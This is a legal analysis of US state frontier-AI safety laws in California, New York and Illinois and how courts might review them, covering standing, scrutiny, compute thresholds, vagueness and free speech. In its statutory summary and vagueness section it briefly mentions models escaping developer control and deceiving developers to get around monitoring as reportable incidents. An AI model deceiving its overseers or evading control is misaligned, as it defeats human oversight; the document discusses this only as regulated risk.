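# Can Courts Constrain AI Safety Mandates?

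## What do AI safety mandates require, and what can a court do about them?

An AI safety mandate is a legal duty on AI developers, meant to reduce the harm their models may cause. In September 2025 California adopted the first American law on the safety of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. The laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report dangerous incidents to the state. Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor.

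A developer that objects to one of these laws can challenge it in court. Under the power of judicial review, American courts can refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, or a state statute that conflicts with federal law. A judge can hold a provision invalid and forbid officials to enforce it, but cannot write a better one or strike one down merely because its burdens outweigh its benefits. The outcome of a challenge therefore depends heavily on what the statute requires.

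### The statutes

California's law had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He then convened a working group to draft a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill. That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It binds the companies that build models, whereas most earlier AI bills were aimed at businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers, according to MultiState (2025).

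SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

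A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its account of how it assesses and manages these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it then takes, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The California Legislature fixed the topics but left the content to the developer, and it prescribed no test or pass mark. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a promise that companies used to make voluntarily now binds them once they have published it.

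Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report at or before each release. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

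Developers report other information only to the government. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Only the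 Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*) on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would soon amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes replaced thresholds based on the cost of computing with a $500 million revenue test, reduced penalties, and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

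The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and put a near-copy of SB 53 in its place, with effect from January 1, 2027. The thresholds are the same. The differences are mostly stricter:

- A developer has 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
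- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- The new office can write rules, and may consider adding reporting and publication requirements to those in the act.
- No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the office's costs paid.

The disclosure statement lists the developer's names and addresses, main owners and three contact people, and the developer renews it every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

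Illinois enacted the third of these laws when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing one core template, and the statutory texts support this, often matching word for word. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify a yearly independent audit as the requirement that sets SB 315 apart. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one stage amended SB 53 to require yearly audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not require them.

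Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow a year later. The auditor checks the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but nobody has to certify that the model is safe. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Incident deadlines, penalties and the filing rule largely match New York's, except that Illinois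 developers renew the filing every year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators voted against it. A company that supports a bill can still challenge the resulting law, but its support leaves fewer likely plaintiffs.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on the data used to train them. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers any system available to Californians that was released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include a high-level summary with twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, so small firms must post the same information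 as large ones. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, as well as defense systems available only to federal bodies. AB 2013 is a borderline safety mandate, since it contains no findings about danger and no penalty clause, but it is relevant here because a developer has already challenged it in court.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk.

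### Five kinds of duty

AI safety mandates fall into five kinds, and a court would treat each differently. An evaluation duty requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior, or to let others test it. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish information. A reporting duty requires the developer to give information to a government body, which may keep it confidential. An audit duty requires an independent party's check of compliance, and a release condition bars deployment until the developer has met some requirement.

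| | SB 53 (California) | AB 2013 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation duty | Only what the developer's own framework promises | None | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, from 2028 |
| Disclosure duty | Safety framework; transparency report | Training-data documentation | Safety framework; transparency report | Transparency report; from 2028 also framework and redacted audit report |
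| Reporting duty | Incidents within 15 days (24 hours if life is at risk); internal-use risk summaries | None | Incidents within 72 hours (24 if life is at risk); internal-use risk summaries; ownership and contact details | As in the RAISE Act |
| Audit duty | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Release condition | Transparency report due by release | Documentation due before release | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on file | As in the RAISE Act |

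No US statute on frontier models yet imposes a freestanding evaluation duty, meaning a requirement to run specified tests or to give the model to the government for testing. A developer must say how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then do what it said, so it can choose undemanding tests. None of these statutes makes release depend on how safe a model proves to be. A developer meets the conditions in the bottom row by filing its statement, paying its share and posting its report, whatever its evaluations found.

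New York came closest to a stronger mandate. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to the summary in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The amended act has no such prohibition. Whether a state could ban the release of an unsafe model is therefore still a hypothetical question, because nobody has yet had to obey such a law.

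### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law applies. Engineers count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For a language model the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one) on which it trains. The 6 comes from two stages. To process a token the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, but it is good enough to show on which side of a line a planned training run will land.

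A model with a trillion parameters (N = 10^12) trained on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10^13) has C = 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. If the same model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, C would be 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. A model of that size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used only 100 billion parameters per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the three state frontier laws would not cover it.

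SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 also count operations used after the first training run for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the first run and then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the California Legislature seems to have expected it to become outdated. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Department can only advise, so changing the compute threshold takes an act of the legislature.

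### Getting into court

To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct causes and a court order could relieve. A developer subject to SB 53 very likely has standing, but a citizen who merely thinks the law is unconstitutional does not. The Supreme Court held in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) that a plaintiff can sue before breaking a law if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute forbids, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. A trade association can sue on behalf of members who would have standing themselves, as long as the case fits the association's purpose and does not need each member's participation. The defendant is normally the official who would enforce the law, here the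 state attorney general, because states are largely immune from suit in federal court.

The details of the statutes affect who can sue and when. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million must report critical incidents in all three states, but the main penalty clauses do not apply to it. A judge might reasonably doubt that it faces any threat of enforcement unless the attorney general could pursue it under another law. A suit in 2026 over the Illinois audit requirement would face the objection that it is premature, since the first audits are due in 2028. A developer certain to be covered could answer that it must find an auditor and prepare its records well before then.

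Plaintiffs must also decide how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge claims that the law is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks only its use against one party. Facial challenges can achieve more but are harder to win. *United States v. Salerno* (1987) requires the challenger to show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. The bar is somewhat lower for free speech claims, where the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Even so, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two challenges to state social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not worked through the full range of what those laws covered. A facial challenge to SB 53's transparency report requirement would run into the same difficulty, because the report includes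 both items that hardly anyone would contest on free speech grounds, such as a release date and a list of languages, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, where a free speech objection is arguable.

A challenge may also succeed only in part. The three frontier laws are severable, meaning that if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force. A developer that defeated Illinois's audit requirement would still have to file incident reports with the state.

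Because a case can take years, challengers usually ask at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement while the case proceeds. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether the Navy's sonar training endangered whales. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
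3. the balance of hardships tips in its favor;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The Court held in *Winter* that irreparable harm must be likely, rejecting a looser rule that required only a possibility. When the government is the defendant, judges tend to treat the third and fourth factors as one. In free speech cases, they count even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm, so the decision depends mostly on the likelihood of success. That likelihood depends heavily on how demanding a test the judge applies.

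### Levels of scrutiny

Constitutional tests differ in what they demand of a law and in who has to prove it. American courts use three main levels.

| Level | What the law must satisfy | Who must show it | Where it typically applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis review | Some conceivable legitimate reason supports it | The challenger must rule out every such reason | Ordinary regulation of business |
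| Intermediate scrutiny | It advances a substantial interest without burdening much more than needed | The government | Commercial speech; rules that burden speech whatever its content |
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The government | Rules that target speech for its content |

The table mainly covers speech and equal treatment. Courts apply separate tests to claims about property, searches, vague wording or a lack of legal authority.

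The level of scrutiny a court chooses can affect whether a law survives. Three federal courts recently applied different levels to the same Texas law, which required websites with a large share of sexual material to verify that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age-verification rule. The court of appeals applied rational basis review and lifted that part of the injunction. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule.

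The same analysis applies to SB 53's requirement that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. On rational basis review the state would win easily, because legislators could reasonably have believed that publication makes developers more careful, and California need not produce evidence that it does. Under intermediate scrutiny the state would have to show that the risk is real and that publication helps reduce it. The right to redact trade secrets would help it argue that the burden is moderate. Under strict scrutiny the state would also have to show that no alternative less burdensome to speech would be adequate. Confidential reporting is a possible alternative that the state might struggle to rule out, since large developers already send their assessments of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence under SB 53.

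## Why will courts not strike down an AI safety law for being unwise?

For about forty years, American courts struck down business regulations that judges considered unreasonable. They relied on the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges took "liberty" to include the freedom to make contracts, and decided for themselves whether a law had a good enough reason to restrict it. If courts still worked this way, a developer could ask a judge to decide whether Illinois's yearly audit is worth what it costs. The Supreme Court abandoned the practice in 1937, and over the following decades it made the replacement, rational basis review, more and more lenient.

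### From bakeries to cable television

The period takes its name from *Lochner v. New York* (1905). New York had limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty a week. The state charged Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner, with letting an employee work more than sixty hours in one week, according to the edited opinion in Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York*. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the limit because it interfered with bakers' freedom to agree on their own hours and was not needed to protect their health. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in dissent that the majority had read a laissez-faire economic theory into the Constitution. The Court later struck down a minimum wage for women and a rule fixing the weight of loaves of bread.

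The U.S. Supreme Court considered the minimum wage again in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a hotel maid, sued for the difference between her pay and the minimum that Washington State had set for women. The hotel argued that the law violated freedom of contract. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that the Constitution protects liberty but does not mention freedom of contract, and that no liberty is absolute. Parrish won, and the Court overruled its earlier minimum wage decision.

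A year later, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the cream. The justices said they would presume that facts supported the ban even if Congress had recorded none. Justice Harlan Stone suggested in the opinion's fourth footnote that this presumption might be weaker when a law conflicts with a specific prohibition in the Constitution, restricts the political process, or targets "discrete and insular minorities". The footnote largely explains why AI developers base their lawsuits on speech, property and searches, which the Bill of Rights mentions, and seldom on the cost of compliance.

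In *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that it accepted might impose "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases." The law forbade opticians to fit or duplicate lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an ophthalmologist, even to put a customer's old lenses into new frames. The trial court had struck the rule down as unnecessary after finding that opticians could measure a broken lens with ordinary skill and a mechanical device. Justice William O. Douglas answered that some prescriptions contain instructions for fitting, and the legislature might have thought this common enough to require a prescription every time. Or it might have wanted people to have their eyes examined more often. He did not ask whether the legislators had actually had either reason in mind.

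*Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963) extended the same treatment to outright bans. Kansas had barred everyone except lawyers from "debt adjusting", or arranging repayment plans for people in debt, and Frank Skrupa, who ran such a business, sued. All nine justices voted to uphold the law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that arguments for the usefulness of debt adjusting should be made to the legislature, and he declined to treat "prohibitory" laws differently from "regulatory" ones. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes the opinion as rejecting *Lochner*'s reasoning "root and branch". A state ban on releasing certain AI models would therefore face the same lenient due process test as a requirement to file a form, unless it also infringed a right such as free speech.

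The U.S. Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the test in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress had required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership or management and did not use a public right-of-way, such as a street. Companies that used a satellite dish to serve separately owned buildings argued that the distinction violated equal protection, the principle that government may not treat similar people differently without an adequate reason. The court of appeals could think of no reason for the distinction and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supply one. The FCC replied that it knew of none beyond those one judge had already suggested. The court of appeals then struck the distinction down, and the Supreme Court reversed.

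Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion set out the following rules for economic and social laws that neither classify people along suspect lines, such as race, nor infringe a fundamental right:

- The law stands if any reasonably conceivable state of facts could provide a rational basis for it.
- The challenger must negate every conceivable basis.
- It does not matter whether the legislature actually had the reason in mind.
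- The legislature may act on rational speculation, without evidence or data.
- Where it has to draw a line somewhere, the exact position is "virtually unreviewable".

### The case against counting compute

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set this kind of threshold at 10^26 training operations. Many researchers think, with good evidence, that it is a poor way to identify dangerous models.

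*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects training figures that show how much the compute threshold can miss. The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and the research group Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's two models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
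| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |

By these figures, none of the four would be a frontier model under the state laws. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025, and it was far more capable than GPT-4 though it used only about three times the compute.

One reason for such gaps is algorithmic progress. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed threat to regulation by compute. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, four times the threshold, would take only 5 × 10^25 in three years, so the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

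Distillation can also keep a model under the compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the cost. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning and costs much less. By the usual estimate, a model of that size would have to train on more than a quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The finding may not hold for larger models, and a small student does not match the best large ones. The teacher's training compute probably would not count toward the student's total, because the laws count the compute that went into a model and its modifications.

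The objection that has gained the most force concerns inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A model can often do better without further training if it reasons longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but there is little dispute that more inference can make up for less training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference, predicts a further shift toward inference, and recommends that any measure of performance include both.

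Fine-tuning is a different problem because it can change a model's behavior considerably while adding little to the compute count. The state laws include fine-tuning compute in the total, but it is typically less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Even most critics of compute thresholds want to keep them in some role. Ansari concludes from the literature that thresholds are still useful for a first screening of potentially dangerous models but are insufficient on their own. That is a serious criticism in a policy debate, but a court challenge based on it would probably fail, because a law that works as a rough first screen has a rational basis.

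### Applying *Beach* to the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and a rival uses 9 × 10^25 to train one that performs just as well in tests for dangerous capabilities. Both have more than $500 million in revenue, but only the first has to publish a safety framework. The first developer sues, claiming a denial of equal protection.

The judge first asks whether the law classifies people along suspect lines or infringes a fundamental right. Companies that use a lot of computing power are not a suspect class. If the developer also argues that the framework is compelled speech, a stricter test may apply to that claim, but it does not apply to the claim that the law treats companies unequally based on how much computing power they use.

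Next the judge looks for any conceivable reason for drawing the line where it is. The state can offer several. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A developer that can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, but often discovers a model's capabilities only afterwards. Any one of these reasons would be enough, and the judge could rely on it even if the state's lawyers never raised it.

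The developer must then rule out every such reason, and the research is no longer useful for this. *Lee Optical* lets a legislature deal with part of a problem and leave the rest for later, so the law could survive even if it misses capable models, as the figure for GPT-5 suggests it does. Oklahoma had exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, and the Court replied that reform "may take one step at a time". Proof that some models above the line are harmless would not help much either, since many of the prescriptions Oklahoma required were useless too. To win, the developer would have to show that nobody could reasonably believe that training compute is related to risk, which even the threshold's critics do not claim.

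A challenger could argue instead that the line is too easy to evade. The satellite companies in *Beach* made a similar argument, pointing out that an operator could grow as large as it liked and keep its exemption by putting a separate dish on every building. The Court answered that the cost of the extra dishes would itself limit an operator's size. A state could give a similar answer about inference, since a developer that trains less and uses more compute per answer pays for that compute with every query.

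The developer also could not object that the legislature should have chosen 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Any threshold would put some similar models on opposite sides, and *Beach* makes the choice of where to draw such a line almost unreviewable. The $500 million revenue test is safe for the same reason.

A challenger has one possible way around all this. The Court wrote in *Carolene Products* that if a law depends on a particular state of facts, a challenger may show that those facts "have ceased to exist". It cited *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), which concerned rent control in Washington, D.C., during a housing emergency that the landlords said had ended. A developer might similarly argue in 2030 that training compute is no longer linked to danger. The argument is respectable but faces two obstacles. The Court said in *Beach* that legislative choices are "not subject to courtroom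 factfinding", which is hard to reconcile with a trial about the state of AI research. The developer would also have to show that the link had disappeared entirely, while the literature so far shows only that it has weakened. A judge would have another reason to leave the matter to the state, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

State courts can be stricter when they apply their own constitutions. The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), when it struck down a requirement that eyebrow threaders complete 750 hours of training. If a state with a similar tradition adopted a costly AI law, a developer might have a better chance of defeating it under the state constitution than under the federal one.

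### Spite and favoritism

A law can fail even rational basis review if its only purpose is to hurt people whom the legislature dislikes. In *U.S. Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households containing unrelated people. The legislative record suggested that Congress had meant to exclude "hippies". The government said the rule was meant to prevent fraud, but it did so little to prevent fraud that the justices did not believe this. The Court has decided only a handful of cases this way, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) it said that the laws in those cases had no discernible purpose except harm.

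The frontier laws are very different from this, because they cover anyone who crosses the thresholds and aim to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, which nobody thinks are invented concerns. A few legislators' insults about technology companies would not change that. It would be different if a state wrote a law to reach only one company, just after that company had criticized the governor, and the law imposed duties with no plausible connection to safety.

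Favoritism is a more realistic accusation, and the federal courts of appeals disagree about whether a law may exist only to protect an industry from competition. The leading cases concern state rules that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit struck down Tennessee's rule because it could find no purpose except to protect funeral directors from competition. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit upheld a similar Oklahoma rule and held that protecting a local industry is a legitimate purpose in itself. The Fifth Circuit sided with the Sixth in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) and let Benedictine monks in Louisiana sell the caskets they made. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

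California and New York both have frontier AI laws, but their federal circuits disagree on whether a law may protect favored businesses for its own sake. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, said in *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008) that this is not a legitimate purpose, and it struck down an exemption from a pest control licensing law. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, held in *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015) that economic favoritism can be a rational basis for a law. A developer challenging a law as favoritism would therefore do better to sue in California.

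A developer that complained that the law favors its competitors would still probably lose. A large developer could object that the revenue test favors small firms, but a legislature may reasonably spare businesses for which compliance would cost more than it was worth. The Court accepted a similar reason for the exemption in *Beach*. A newcomer could argue that safety laws protect incumbents, because a company with thousands of employees can easily absorb the cost of a compliance department. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill fits this theory, but they may also have supported it because they think such rules are needed, or because they already did much of what it requires. The design of the frontier laws also counts against the theory, because they put the heaviest duties on established firms, whereas Tennessee put the burden on outsiders and spared the established firms.

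Safety was also an implausible justification in the casket cases. Louisiana did not require a casket for burial, so it could hardly claim that an amateur's casket was dangerous. An AI developer would have to show that publishing assessments of catastrophic risk has as little to do with preventing catastrophes.

### Vagueness

Due process also requires a law to be clear. A statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it against whomever they like. Unlike an argument that a law is unwise, a vagueness challenge does not require a judge to second-guess the legislature's aims. xAI makes this challenge in its lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law.

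Courts demand more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court explained that economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can be expected to study the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, and less when a law restricts speech. The frontier laws carry civil penalties, and the companies that face them employ lawyers, so a developer who challenged one as vague would start at a disadvantage on most of these points.

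"Catastrophic risk" is the central term in all three laws. Its definition gives exact casualty and damage figures, but the words "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute" are uncertain. Courts have applied such words for generations in accident and securities cases, where the harm has usually happened already. Under these laws, a developer has to judge the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

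The best authority for a challenger is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Federal law increased the prison sentences of people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, a category that included crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as burglary, and guess how dangerous that was. The Court found this hopelessly indeterminate, but it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A developer assessing a particular model using test results looks more like the second situation. California also lets developers set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, so a company will struggle to argue that it had no notice of them.

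The duty to report incidents is more open to challenge. For example, a developer must report that a model deceived it only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Two competent engineers could read the same log and disagree about whether it does, and in New York the developer would have 72 hours to report. A court would be unlikely to strike down the duty in general, since some incidents would be obvious, but a developer penalized over a borderline case would have a much better argument against the penalty.

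Some proposals go further and impose a general duty to be reasonable, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done by requiring developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. "Reasonable care" is the basis of ordinary negligence law, even though it sounds vague, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that the law often punishes people for misjudging a matter of degree. But in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because the law did not indicate what a price should be compared with. A duty of reasonable care for AI would be safer from a vagueness challenge if it referred to industry standards or published guidance, particularly while experts disagree about which precautions work.

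A vagueness challenge to the compute threshold is unlikely to succeed. A developer can generally calculate whether its model is above or below 10^26, though it may be unclear in marginal cases which later changes count as "material modifications". The alternatives that critics prefer would be less clear. Ansari reports Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that considers several sources of capability besides compute. This framework might track danger better, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had built and tested the model, and perhaps argued with the state about how to weight each source. A legislature that adopts a better proxy for danger therefore has less protection against a vagueness claim. It can manage that risk, for instance by specifying in the statute which tests and scores count.

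### Is so much deference justified?

James Bradley Thayer made the classic argument for deference before *Lochner*, in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893). He argued that judges should strike down a statute only when the legislature's mistake is so clear that it is not open to rational question. Voters can remove legislators who make bad policy, but not federal judges. John Hart Ely later developed the ideas of footnote four in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), arguing that courts should mainly step in when the political process has broken down, as when a majority shuts a minority out. The largest AI companies are not shut out of politics, so that example does not describe them.

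There is also a practical argument, and it is stronger for AI than for eyeglasses. A court learns about a technology from the evidence that two opposing parties choose to present, and it may rule years later. Legislatures can revise a law sooner. New York replaced the RAISE Act's cost-based thresholds little more than three months after the governor signed the first version. But legislatures do not always act quickly, and an outdated threshold could stay in force for a long time.

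Critics reply that *Beach* went well beyond deference. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result, but he wrote in his concurrence that review under the "conceivable set of facts" test is "tantamount to no review at all". The Institute for Justice, in *The Rational Basis Test*, adds that judges end up inventing reasons for the government, since they cannot otherwise tell whether the challenger has ruled out every conceivable one. The institute is hardly neutral, since it is a law firm that represented the casket sellers in all three coffin cases. But its description is accurate, and it is odd for a judge to help one side in this way.

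David Bernstein defended parts of the older approach in *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011), arguing that historians had treated *Lochner* unfairly and that freedom of contract sometimes protected vulnerable people. Teaching American History gives the example of *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which the Court used freedom of contract to strike down a Louisville ordinance that barred white residents from selling property to Black buyers on mostly white blocks. The example supports Bernstein's point, but courts today would strike down such an ordinance as racial discrimination and would not need a general power to review economic policy.

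The critics are most persuasive when a legislature burdens a small business to benefit a better-connected competitor. Among the AI laws, AB 2013 comes closest to this, because a startup must post the same documentation as Google. The frontier laws fit that description poorly. They would probably also satisfy Stevens, who wanted more than a conceivable explanation when a law burdens one group and spares a similar one. California passed its frontier law after a veto, a working group on frontier models and public legislative analysis, so the state could point to reasons its legislators actually considered.

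## Is building, training or releasing an AI model protected speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, so a law that restricts speech seldom gets the lenient review under which the Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's rules for opticians. If building a model is conduct, like building a car, rather than speech, any conceivable reason is enough to uphold a safety mandate. A judge has to decide which it is before weighing the mandate's benefits against its burdens.

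The answer depends on which of a developer's activities is at issue. Developers collect text, run computers for months to train a model, store the weights and sell access to the model, which writes answers for customers. Courts have said little about AI models themselves, but they have ruled on publishing software, selling data and arranging social media feeds, each of which resembles part of this work.

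### Code that people read and computers run

In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export strong encryption software, and treated posting the source code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post an encryption program called Snuffle. He won in the trial court in 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the export rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. She found that they worked as a licensing scheme for scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

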